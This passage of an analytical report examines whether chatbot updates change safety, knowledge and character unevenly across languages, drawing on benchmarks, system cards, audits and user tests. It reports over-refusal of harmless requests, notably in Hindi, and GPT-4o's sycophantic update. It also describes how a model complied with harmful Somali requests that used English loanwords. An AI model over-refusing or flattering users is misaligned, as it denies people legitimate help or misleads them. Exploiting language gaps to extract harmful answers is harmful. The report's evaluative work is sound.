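When the harm was in the image, the first update made the other eight languages slightly worse, by 1.5 points, while English and Chinese improved by 5.8 points. The figures in the table are based on GPT-5's grading. With Qwen-Guard as the grader, the rate in the eight languages instead fell from 40.6% to 39.0%, a slight improvement. English and Chinese improved more under both graders, so the uneven shift is better established than the regression.

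Shi and colleagues expect some hidden risks to become apparent as models improve, because a model that learns to read Arabic text in an image can comply with requests it previously misunderstood.

Shi and colleagues translated two sets of harmless prompts, one of them XSTest, and added suitable images. All three generations refused at most 1.5% of these prompts in either group of languages, so the safety gains didn't come from refusing everything.

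The averages also combine different model sizes in each generation, with 2 and 7 billion parameters for Qwen2-VL, 3 and 7 billion for Qwen2.5-VL, and 2, 4 and 8 billion for Qwen3-VL. Size has a large effect. The unsafe response rate of Qwen2.5-VL was 54.8% at 3 billion parameters and 38.2% at 7 billion. However, the average size hardly changed between generations, so it probably doesn't explain the widening gap. The rate also fell between models of the same size, from about 52% for Qwen2-VL at 7 billion parameters to 38.2% for Qwen2.5-VL. Shi and colleagues don't break these rates down by language, so the uneven shift can't be calculated at a fixed size.

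Their results for larger models show a bigger apparent regression. From Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters to Qwen3-VL with 32 billion, the unsafe response rate for harm in the text fell from 23.7% to 14.3% in English and Chinese but rose from 26.5% to 34.7% in the other eight languages. The gap between the two groups widened by 17.5 points, but the newer model is less than half the size of the older one, so the change can't be attributed to the version alone. A company that switched to the newer model to save money would still have exposed its users to the whole effect, and would have seen an improvement if it had tested only in English and Chinese.

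None of this directly covers minority languages. The eight other languages are Arabic, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish, several of which have a lot of text online. Shi and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to languages with very few resources. The overall rate fell in each of the ten languages across the three generations of smaller models, but the paper gives full figures by language for only one model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL.

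### A benchmark with changing prompts

Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) covers newer commercial models, but in fewer languages. A program collects new AI laws and policies, turns them into risk categories, and writes harmful prompts for each category in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A grader model scores a refusal 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5, and full compliance 0.

Naphade compares each model's English score with its score on all four languages together. Two of the 14 models had perfect scores, and the other 12 scored an average of 0.03 lower on the four-language set. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53, while the two DeepSeek models were slightly safer on the four-language set. Because English makes up a quarter of that set, these comparisons understate the gap between English and the other three languages. Gemini's average in those three must have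 been about 0.49.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the perfect scores, in every category and language, because their developers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores therefore don't show how either model would behave without a filter. If the next version refused less often in Portuguese, this test would show no change as long as the filter kept blocking the prompts. The test also doesn't measure how often the filters block harmless requests in any language.

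This is a single round of testing, so it measures gaps between languages, not change over time. Later rounds could measure change, but only if they keep the old prompts. Naphade gave the same models both the English prompts from the 2024 edition of the benchmark and the new ones. Scores averaged 0.06 lower on the new prompts, and DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 0.69 to 0.49. A tester who used the old prompts for one version and the new prompts for the next could mistake a harder test for a regression.

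### Outside audits

Several organizations outside the AI companies have audited chatbots in more than one language. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), government bodies from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom examined how well safeguards work across languages, mainly to improve testing methods. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, audited ten chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the answers either contained a false claim or were non-responses. The figure doesn't show which was more common, and an update might reduce one while increasing the other.

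It's hard to find an audit that has put the same questions to successive model versions and published the results by language. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, has published two multilingual audits within a year. *Talking Points* (2025) put questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and found that almost a fifth of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. In September 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) examined answers to questions about US elections in English and Spanish. Both audits include Spanish, but their questions and chatbots differ, so comparing them wouldn't show whether any chatbot got better or worse for Spanish speakers.

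A single round of testing can show little about the cause of a gap between languages, as an audit of Persian answers illustrates. *Lost in Translation* (2026), by the Anti-Defamation League, a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism, tested GPT-5, Gemini 3-Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 in March 2026. It asked eight questions about antisemitism and the Iran war, ten times in English and ten times in Persian, and judged every model's answers to be worse in Persian. ChatGPT provided nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in Persian. When asked whether Americans were dying in the war, Gemini cited American casualties in English but treated the war as hypothetical in Persian.

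The researchers machine-translated the Persian answers before analyzing them, and a native speaker checked a random sample of only 20. The audit's reported total of 800 answers also doesn't match its stated design, which gives 640. But translation is unlikely to explain differences as large as the missing links and the hypothetical war.

Even so, the audit can't show whether an update caused them. The lack of links suggests that ChatGPT may not have searched the web when answering in Persian. A developer can change when ChatGPT searches without training a new model. ADL couldn't explain why the models so often missed current events in Persian.

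Repeating the audit on newer models would help, but comparing their answers with those from March would not isolate the effect of an update. The war began on February 28, 2026, nine days before the tests started. A new version may by now have been trained on text about it, and any version that searches the web can find more Persian pages about it. A tester would have to give the old and new versions the same prompts on the same day, which becomes impossible once the developer withdraws the old one. ADL's press release came out on July 8, more than three months after the tests.

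The ISD audit of election answers has a similar problem. On October 20, 2026, less than two months after the audit was published, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now included voting information "across languages" from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local election officials. This may have improved the Spanish answers. Asking the same questions again would show whether it did, and whether Spanish speakers gained as much as English speakers.

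## What developers report by language at each release

Before every release, a developer can test a new chatbot next to the version it replaces, which outsiders often can't do. Anthropic publishes such results in system cards, documents that describe how it tested a new model. Each card includes scores for several older models on the same questions, so readers can compare versions.

Five of these cards cover February to July 2026: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its 2026 *System Cards* for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Sonnet is Anthropic's cheaper line, and Opus is a more capable one. Mythos Preview was more capable still, but only selected partners could use it, for cybersecurity work.

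For all five models, Anthropic tested refusals in the same seven languages: English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It also tested knowledge with multiple-choice tests such as GMMLU (42 languages), MILU (11) and INCLUDE (44). Of these cards, the last to report refusal results separately for each language is from April, and the last to do so for knowledge is from May.

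| Model | Refusals in seven languages | Knowledge |
| - | - | - |
| Sonnet 4.6 (February) | Each language | GMMLU for English and 12 low-resource languages, averages for the other 29; MILU for each language |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Each language | MMMLU, another multilingual test |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Pooled | GMMLU as in February; averages for MILU and INCLUDE |
| Sonnet 5 (June) | Pooled | Averages only |
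| Opus 5 (July) | Pooled | Averages only |

### Two releases with separate results for refusals

The February and April cards are the best public evidence in this report on how refusals changed in commercial models, because Anthropic gave the old and new models the same prompts in each language. The table shows over-refusal for Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, and the unsafe response rate for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The shifts are uneven, and are given in percentage points calculated from Anthropic's figures.

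| Language | Over-refusal, Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | Uneven shift | Unsafe responses, Opus 4.6 → Mythos Preview | Uneven shift |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| English | 0.04% → 0.21% | – | 1.63% → 2.36% | – |
| Arabic | 0.06% → 0.45% | +0.22 | 0.29% → 2.10% | +1.08 |
| Chinese | 0.13% → 0.34% | +0.04 | 0.64% → 2.47% | +1.10 |
| French | 0.09% → 0.24% | −0.02 | 0.84% → 2.22% | +0.65 |
| Hindi | 0.13% → 0.94% | +0.64 | 0.41% → 1.94% | +0.80 |
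| Korean | 0.07% → 0.43% | +0.19 | 0.49% → 1.99% | +0.77 |
| Russian | 0.05% → 0.25% | +0.03 | 0.80% → 2.03% | +0.50 |

Sonnet 4.6 refused harmless requests more often than Sonnet 4.5 in every language, and the increase was largest in Hindi. The chance that a Hindi speaker would be refused when asking a harmless question on a sensitive subject rose from about 1 in 770 to 1 in 106. Anthropic does not report margins of error by language, but scaling up the margin for all languages combined gives roughly ±0.2 percentage points for Hindi, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

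Anthropic disclosed this regression, reporting that Sonnet 4.6 refused more harmless requests than its predecessor and that refusal rates were slightly higher in Arabic, Hindi and Korean. It called the variation between languages minor, which is fair for rates below 1%. But it compared the languages within the new model and did not discuss how much the refusal rate had changed in each.

The same update reduced unsafe responses from 1.42% to 0.61% in English and from 2.13% to 0.20% in Hindi. Sonnet 4.6 seems to have become more cautious in general, and more so in Hindi than in English. Its over-refusal rate rose by almost five times as many percentage points in Hindi as in English, so changes in English do not always transfer to other languages in weaker form.

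Mythos Preview, by contrast, did worse than Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that it responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6, with "minimal observed differences" between languages. Mythos Preview's rates in the seven languages are within about half a point of each other. But the unsafe response rate rose more outside English than with Opus 4.6, by an average of 1.55 points in the other six languages compared with 0.73 points in English, and in Arabic it was seven times as high as before.

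The gap between languages was small in Mythos Preview because Opus 4.6, like some of the models in the Stanford study, had been least safe in English. The other languages started with lower rates of unsafe responses and ended about level with English. A tester who looked only at Mythos Preview would have seen no cause for concern in any particular language, even though the change from Opus 4.6 was about twice as large in the other languages as in English.

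The margin of error on these shifts is, by a rough estimate, 0.6 points, so the Arabic and Chinese shifts are probably real, while the Russian one could be due to chance. Anthropic attributes almost all of the overall decline to questions about illegal drugs, which Mythos Preview answered inappropriately more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Over-refusal fell in every language, from 0.39% to 0.03% in English and from 1.11% to 0.06% in Hindi. Mythos Preview never replaced Opus 4.6 for the public, so these results compare two models rather than describe a change ordinary users experienced.

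### Why figures from different cards don't connect

With five cards in a row, it's tempting to follow one language from card to card. But Anthropic keeps changing the tests, and the changes can be larger than the differences between models. Sonnet 4.6 appears in four of the cards, with these unsafe response rates across the seven languages:

| Card | Sonnet 4.6's unsafe response rate |
| - | - |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.62% |
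| Mythos Preview | 1.47% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.82% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.29% |

The last two figures are for the model without a system prompt. Anthropic added a category on illegal drugs in April, and in May it switched to a grader model that catches more moderate violations. It warns in each card that scores for older models may differ from those it published earlier.

The new tests also affected languages unequally. Between the February and April cards, Sonnet 4.6's unsafe response rate rose by 1.39 points in English and 0.48 in Hindi, although only the test had changed. Anyone who treated the two cards as two versions would find an uneven shift of −0.91 points in Hindi, larger than most of the shifts in the table above.

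### Pooled results

In May, Anthropic reorganized the safety results by subject and began to report two figures for each model, one without a system prompt and one for claude.ai, its chat product. Having both figures is useful because the system prompt affects refusals a lot. But Anthropic stopped breaking the results down by language, and didn't explain why in its account of the reorganization.

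Over-refusal on claude.ai rose from 0.99% with Sonnet 4.6 to 1.54% with Sonnet 5, but readers can no longer see how much it changed in each language. If the seven languages count equally, over-refusal could have risen by 0.55 points in every language, or by nearly 4 points in one and not at all in the others. The previous Sonnet update raised over-refusal most in Hindi, so it isn't safe to assume the rise was even.

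Anthropic says the increase was concentrated in harmless questions about explosives, such as those about safety procedures. It attributes a rise in unsafe responses from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 (2.54% to 3.66% without a system prompt) mainly to answers on illegal drugs and disordered eating. Neither explanation rules out a difference between languages, since Mythos Preview's decline also came mostly from one subject and was still larger outside English.

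### Knowledge in Igbo and Yoruba

MMLU is a widely used English multiple-choice test of knowledge. GMMLU, from Cohere Labs, extends it to 41 other languages, including Igbo, Yoruba and Chichewa. MILU, from the Indian research group AI4Bharat, covers English and ten Indian languages, and its questions depend more on local culture. INCLUDE takes its questions from regional school and professional exams instead of translating them.

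The cards for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 give GMMLU scores for individual low-resource languages. These are percentages of correct answers, and each half of the table comes from one card:

| Language | Sonnet 4.5 (February) | Sonnet 4.6 (February) | Sonnet 4.6 (May) | Opus 4.7 (May) | Opus 4.8 (May) |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| English | 93.1 | 92.9 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 92.9 |
| Igbo | 77.9 | 76.7 | 71.9 | 81.3 | 82.9 |
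| Yoruba | 73.2 | 80.3 | 76.9 | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| Average of 12 low-resource languages | 81.3 | 83.8 | 79.2 | 86.2 | 87.4 |

From Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, Yoruba gained 7.1 points while Igbo lost 1.2, the only decline among the twelve low-resource languages. Anthropic lists Igbo among the weakest languages but doesn't mention the decline. The summary figures improved, with the average gap to English shrinking from 5.4 to 4.4 points and the worst gap from 19.9 to 16.2. The worst gap shrank even though Igbo's own gap grew from 15.2 to 16.2, because Yoruba had the worst gap in the old model and Igbo had it in the new one.

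The decline is small, and Anthropic gives no margins of error for these scores. The two models also had different settings for thinking, the text a model writes to work through a question before answering. Sonnet 4.6 ran at its highest setting, and Sonnet 4.5 ran with a fixed limit. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, knowledge scores rose in all twelve low-resource languages, while the English score fell by half a point.

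Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.8 points lower in Igbo in May than in February, but only 1.1 points lower in English. A likely reason is that it did less thinking in the May test. In February, Anthropic found that the highest thinking setting raised Sonnet 4.6's average GMMLU score by about 7 points compared with no thinking. If less thinking is the cause, a developer who reduces a chatbot's default thinking to save money could make its answers much worse in Igbo while English speakers barely notice.

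Knowledge scores can improve while refusals get worse. On MILU, Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.8% in Hindi, up from 91.0%, and did better in Hindi than in English. In the same update, its over-refusal rate in Hindi rose sevenfold. Hawkins and colleagues found a similar pattern in small open models, where knowledge scores poorly predicted changes in refusals. Anthropic also acknowledges that multiple-choice tests may not capture fluency, grammar or cultural awareness.

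### Honesty and character

Most of Anthropic's honesty tests are in English. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added ECLeKTic, a set of factual questions from Google in twelve languages. Each question comes from a Wikipedia article that existed in only one of those languages when Google built the test. Google then translated the question into the other eleven, so a model often has to recall in one language what it learned in another. Anthropic subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model scores higher by declining to answer than by guessing wrong.

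ECLeKTic could measure how well honesty carries over between languages, but the discussion of the results covers all twelve languages together. The results also can't be compared with those in Opus 4.6's own card, because Anthropic asked each question only in its original language for that card. The cards for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 have no separate section on multilingual honesty.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but made slightly more false factual claims, and that it stated some answers confidently when it was unsure. This regression in honesty was announced, but without a breakdown by language, the published results can't show whether it is worse in Yoruba than in English. It could well be, since fine-tuning can raise a model's confidence in low-resource languages without adding knowledge.

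Anthropic describes changes in character for each model as a whole rather than by language. It found Sonnet 5 less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralizing in tone. Opus 4.8 wrote longer and more elaborate refusals than Opus 4.7. Speakers of other languages might have noticed either change more or less than English speakers did. Four of the five cards include the same warning: "Output quality varies by language."

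### What a speaker of a smaller language can find out

The table shows what someone could learn about their own language from the five cards.

| Language | Refusals | Factual honesty | Knowledge |
| - | - | - | - |
| Hindi | Separate results until April, pooled since | Pooled result in April | Separate MILU scores in February, averages since |
| Yoruba | No test reported | No test reported | Separate GMMLU scores until May, averages since |
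| Basque and Welsh | No test reported | No test reported | No separate scores |

For some languages and updates, Anthropic looked for a regression and found none. For example, unsafe responses fell in all seven languages from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, and MILU scores rose in every language.

Since May, Anthropic has tested refusals in Hindi but has not published the Hindi results separately. A regression there would not be silent in the strict sense, because Anthropic has the Hindi answers and can check them, but Hindi speakers can't see the results.

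The cards list no refusal tests in Yoruba, Basque or Welsh, so the lack of a reported regression in these languages is not evidence that none occurred. Anthropic may have run such tests privately, but as far as outsiders know, a regression would be silent.

A card also describes a model only as it was at release. Anthropic tests claude.ai with a nearly final system prompt and notes that it often changes system prompts later.

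The cards do allow some comparison between companies. In the May tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.4% on GMMLU in Yoruba, Opus 4.8 scored 84.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83.8%. These figures compare only the models' knowledge, at one point in time. The broadest evidence on other developers' safety testing is still the 2025 review by Yong and colleagues, who found that few system reports described safety testing in several languages. Practice may have improved since.

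### The case for testing few languages

Cost is the most obvious reason to test only a few languages. Every new language needs translated prompts, people to check them and a grader that works in that language. Testing long conversations adds to the cost. In one test, Anthropic has a model play a user at risk of suicide or self-harm, and scores the whole conversation. Opus 5 responded appropriately 69% of the time without a system prompt, with a margin of error of 9 points, which implies about 100 conversations. Anthropic would need about 700 to get the same precision in each of seven languages. Cost is a good reason not to test everything in Welsh, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic pools results from seven languages it already tests, since publishing them separately would take only one more table.

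Another reason is that the scores are nearly perfect. When a model handles 99% of requests well in every language, the remaining differences may be too small to matter, but a nearly perfect score can also mean that the test is easy. Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% of the standard harmless requests in English, but 8.5% of a harder set that wrapped harmless questions in elaborate justifications. Sonnet 4.6 refused only 0.18% of the harder set, a far bigger change than any in the standard test.

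Anthropic ran the harder set only in English, so nobody outside the company knows whether Hindi speakers got the same improvement. It retired the set in May because recent models had nearly perfect scores. That is a sensible reason to stop testing in English, but the scores don't show how the models perform in other languages.

The last argument is that refusals rely on mechanisms shared across languages. If refusals transfer, a fault in the model should show up in at least one of the seven languages, which use six scripts. This is probably true of faults that affect the whole model. But Anthropic's grouping for GMMLU classes Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean and Russian as high-resource languages and Hindi as mid-resource. None of the seven is low-resource, and transfer is least reliable in low-resource languages, such as those that Oppong and colleagues tested. Anthropic would learn more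 about this risk by adding even one language such as Yoruba or Hausa to the refusal tests than by adding another large European language.

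## Evidence from real conversations and users' reports

Anthropic's system cards describe a model's character as a whole, not language by language. *Claude's values across models and languages*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, compares three models in 20 languages, using real conversations instead of test prompts. Two of the models are successive versions of Opus. Users' reports could in principle cover many more languages, but they usually contain much less detail.

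### How Anthropic measured character

The study builds on *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which identified 3,307 values in hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude. A value here means a consideration that a reply states or demonstrates, such as honesty or encouragement. The researchers describe patterns in Claude's replies and do not claim that the model holds these values.

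Because 3,307 values were too many to compare individually, the researchers merged those with similar meanings into 339. They then drew 309,815 conversations from Claude.ai in which the user had given Claude a subjective task, one with no single right answer. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each of the 60 combinations of model (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7) and language (the 20 most common on Claude.ai). As the grader model, Sonnet 4.6 then marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation.

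To compress these marks into a few numbers, the researchers looked for values that tend to appear together. Replies marked as warm, for example, are often also marked as encouraging and less often as rigorous, so one line from warmth to rigor can summarize many marks at once. In simplified form, a conversation's position on such an axis is

$$\text{position} = \sum_v w_v x_v$$

where $x_v$ is 1 if value $v$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The weight $w_v$ is positive for values at one end of the axis and negative for values at the other. A small set of values largely determines each axis, since most of the 339 contribute little. The researchers kept four axes:

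| Axis | Typical values at one end | Typical values at the other |
| - | - | - |
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth or rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candor or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimization |

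People who write in different languages may also want different things. If Hindi speakers asked for comfort more often than Russian speakers, Claude would look warmer in Hindi even if it responded to the same requests in the same way. The researchers therefore adjusted for each conversation's task and topic, and for the values the user expressed. This makes the study better evidence about Claude's character than a count of warm replies, although the adjustment can only remove differences that the labels record.

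### The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

The table shows each model's average position in standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly how far a typical conversation lies from the average of all conversations.

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
| - | - | - | - |
| Deference or caution | 0.14 toward deference | 0.09 toward deference | 0.24 toward caution |
| Warmth or rigor | 0.17 toward warmth | 0.10 toward rigor | About 0.07 toward rigor |
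| Depth or brevity | 0.14 toward brevity | 0.08 toward brevity | 0.23 toward depth |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, Claude moved 0.33 standard deviations toward caution and 0.31 toward depth. Opus 4.7 more often warned of risks without being asked, challenged false assumptions, criticized users' work and explained its reasoning. Opus 4.6 was more likely to get straight to the point and do only what the user asked for. Opus 4.7 also leaned toward candor and Opus 4.6 toward execution, but the article's text gives no figures for this fourth axis.

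The figure of 0.07 for Opus 4.7 is an estimate that assumes the three models' positions on each axis average to zero. They should, because the models have equal shares of the sample, and they nearly do on the other two axes in the table. The estimate suggests that rigor barely changed between the two versions of Opus, although Anthropic's text describes Opus 4.7 as leaning furthest toward rigor.

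Anthropic calls the differences between models small relative to the variation between conversations. If the positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Opus 4.6 one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same. A user might not notice the difference in one conversation but could over many. Some people on Claude.ai commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models.

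This may not have been a regression. An unrequested warning may help someone who asks for comments on a business plan but annoy someone who wants a quick edit. Some of the difference could also come from the users. Anthropic didn't assign people to models at random, and those still using Opus 4.6 in May may have differed from those using Opus 4.7 in ways the adjustments missed.

### Differences between languages

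Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more likely to use polite language and humor and to praise the user's ideas. It leaned furthest toward rigor in English and Russian, where it more often corrected details and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. It also leaned toward depth in English, brevity in Arabic, candor in Dutch and execution in Indonesian.

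Anthropic suggests that gaps between languages could lead a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who each showed Claude the same business plan to form different opinions of how good it is. *One Model, Many Personalities* (2026), by a product manager who builds multilingual AI products, concludes that a company's quality checks in English won't detect such differences.

Anthropic doesn't know what causes the gaps. It may have less training text in some languages, or text of a different kind, such as more professional writing. Some of the variation may be appropriate, because speakers of different languages have different expectations about politeness and directness. The study doesn't measure what users in each language want.

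The grader model, Sonnet 4.6, may also account for part of the gaps. It might label an ordinary polite Hindi phrase as warm when a Hindi speaker would consider it neutral. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but couldn't rule out remaining bias. The Decoder also notes that the models' profiles match descriptions Anthropic itself had given, so the match isn't an independent check.

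### Whether the update changed languages unevenly

The main text of Anthropic's article doesn't report whether the shift from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 differed by language. It gives averages for each model across all languages, and describes each language across all three models. Those averages can't reveal an uneven shift. The hypothetical positions below, where higher numbers mean more caution, show why:

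| Case | English, old → new | Hindi, old → new |
| - | - | - |
| Both languages change equally | 0.0 → 0.4 | −0.2 → 0.2 |
| Only English changes | −0.2 → 0.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

In both cases, the old model averages −0.1 and the new one 0.3, while English averages 0.2 and Hindi 0.0. Someone who saw only these averages couldn't tell whether Hindi speakers had experienced the same change as English speakers or none.

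The published results contain one hint that the update to Opus 4.7 may have changed Claude more in English than in other languages. Claude's responses were most cautious in English and also leaned toward depth, and these are the two directions in which Opus 4.7 moved. But English responses could just as well have been more cautious and leaned more toward depth in all three models, in which case the update may have affected every language equally.

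Anthropic's data could probably settle the question. With about 5,000 conversations for each model and language, the margin of error on an uneven shift would be roughly 0.06 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the average move toward caution. A stricter threshold of about 0.1 would be sensible, because comparing 19 languages with English on four axes would produce some false alarms. These estimates assume independent conversations, and the margins would be wider if a few people contributed many of them.

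Grader bias would also matter less here than in a comparison between languages. If Sonnet 4.6 overestimates warmth in Hindi equally for both versions of Opus, subtracting the old position from the new one cancels the error. The bias would be a problem only if the grader misjudged one version's Hindi more than the other's.

Even a full breakdown would miss some changes in character. The four axes account for about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments, so an update could change a value that hardly affects any of them. A conversation can also show both ends of some axes, such as depth and brevity or candor and execution, so an update that increased both could leave the average position unchanged. Because the study includes only the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, it almost certainly leaves out Basque and Welsh.

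### Tests by users

Some users have run small tests of their own. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in four languages. The prompts asked each model to score sensitive topics, including religion and abortion, from 0 to 100 according to how important and positive they are for society. Sonnet 4.6 gave most topics similar scores, around 60 to 70, except in Hindi, where it refused to answer in all 20 attempts.

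Sonnet 4.6 refused this Hindi prompt 20 times in a row, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If its refusal rate for the prompt were below 86%, a run of 20 refusals would occur less than 5% of the time. But the result applies only to this prompt, and a single badly translated word could have triggered every refusal.

The result fits Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.6 refused harmless Hindi requests about seven times as often as Sonnet 4.5. But the post includes no tests of Sonnet 4.5, so the refusals show a language gap but don't establish a regression. Giving Sonnet 4.5 the same Hindi prompt 20 times would be an easy way to check whether the problem was new.

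In a similar test, described in *The Cliff Below Which Safety Training Vanishes* (2026), a researcher in Mogadishu whose first language is Somali gave Llama-3-8B 15 harmful requests in each of five languages. The model refused all 15 in both English and French, 14 in Arabic, 7 in Swahili and none in Somali.

The model complied with five of the Somali prompts and misunderstood the other ten. Those five contained words borrowed from English, such as *kombiyuutar* for computer, which apparently helped the model understand the request. When the researcher asked in more idiomatic Somali for a message spreading false news, the model replied that the language seemed to be fictional.

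The test is too small to show whether refusals collapse below some threshold of training data, as the researcher concludes, or decline gradually. With 15 prompts per language, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 75% in Swahili and as high as about 20% in Somali, which would also fit a steady decline. The Swahili translations are also a weakness, because Claude drafted them and the researcher has only a surface knowledge of the language.

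Like the Hindi test, this one measures a language gap, but it would be easier to extend to a later model version. The researcher published the code and data, and anyone can still download Llama 3 and its successors.

### Faults that larger communities noticed

A fault involving a small language may attract attention only when it affects speakers of a larger one. In August 2024, ChatGPT's voice mode answered some British users in Welsh when they spoke English, according to Business Insider's *ChatGPT appears to be getting confused again* (2024). A Financial Times reporter had the same experience. OpenAI blamed Whisper, its speech recognition system. In a 2022 paper, the company had reported that Whisper performed much worse in Welsh than expected and that some of the Welsh training data was English audio misclassified as Welsh.

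A reply in Welsh is an obvious fault to an English speaker, but a Welsh speaker who gets a reply in English may just assume that the product doesn't support Welsh. The incident is good evidence that components other than the main model can mishandle a small language, but it doesn't show that any update made ChatGPT worse for Welsh speakers.

Users may need an even larger community to recognize changes in style. Futurism, citing Wired, reports that Chinese speakers have complained about ChatGPT repeatedly telling them "I will catch you steadily". The phrase may be fine in a single conversation and becomes annoying only through repetition. In a language with few users, people may never compare enough replies to notice that they are all seeing the same phrase.

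### Two failures that developers' tests missed

Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of faults that their tests failed to catch. On August 25, 2025, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on some of its servers that sometimes gave a high probability to characters that should almost never appear. Some people who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters mid-reply. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week, until Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

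Two other faults were degrading replies at the same time, and each caused different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes one stray Thai word but answers a math question correctly still gets full marks. Users' reports helped locate the faults. For example, after Anthropic fixed one of them for Haiku 3.5 by reversing a change, complaints about Opus 3 led it to reverse the same change there.

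Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters. These should work well at detecting Thai characters in an English reply, but they may do little to catch stray Spanish or English words in a Basque reply, because all three languages use the Latin alphabet. Anthropic's account doesn't cover how the fault affected replies in languages other than English.

OpenAI's failure involved a new version of the model itself. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o reached users that April. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thought the votes had probably made the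 problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before release, the new version's scores on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked fine, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. The regression was silent at launch because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, and because its release notes, as it later admitted, contained too little information.

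OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and the change was noticeable enough to draw a quick reaction. Neither account breaks down the effect by language, so Welsh speakers may have received more or less flattery than English speakers.

If the update had made GPT-4o flatter people only in Welsh, OpenAI would probably have taken much longer to find out. Welsh speakers would have barely affected the trial's average results. The expert testers, who gave the only warning about the real update, could have noticed a problem only if they chatted with the model in Welsh and knew the language well enough to judge its tone. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat personality problems as a reason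 to block a launch. Those measures would help Welsh speakers only if OpenAI also applied them in Welsh.

### The story about Croatian

According to a widely repeated story, a GPT model "stopped speaking Croatian" because Croatian users had given its answers too many negative votes. The translation company Ciklopea recounts it in a blog post called *Lost in Translation* (unrelated to the ADL audit of the same name), but attributes it only to the AI community and gives no date, model version or example conversation. The post also includes a sentence that mixes Croatian with a word in Serbian Cyrillic, but an isolated sentence can't show that a model got worse.

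The proposed mechanism is at least possible, since OpenAI did use users' votes to train GPT-4o. If a developer trains a reward model to predict votes, and Croatian speakers give more negative votes than others because the chatbot's Croatian is poor or because they are stricter, the reward model may learn to give Croatian text a low score regardless of its content. Further training would then push the chatbot toward replies that score better, including replies in English.

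If this happened, the attempt to learn from Croatian speakers would have made the product worse for them. A developer could reduce the risk by comparing each vote only with other votes in the same language. Without a version number or an old conversation to repeat, the story is an anecdote and weaker evidence than the tests in Hindi and Somali.

### Why small communities' complaints are few and hard to confirm

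Most people don't rate the answers they get. Mozilla's documentation site for web developers, MDN, briefly offered AI explanations of code in June 2023. Visitors requested 44,229 explanations and voted on 3.34% of them, and 31.1% of the votes were negative. Chatbot users may vote more or less often, but these figures give a rough idea of how much feedback a small community could produce.

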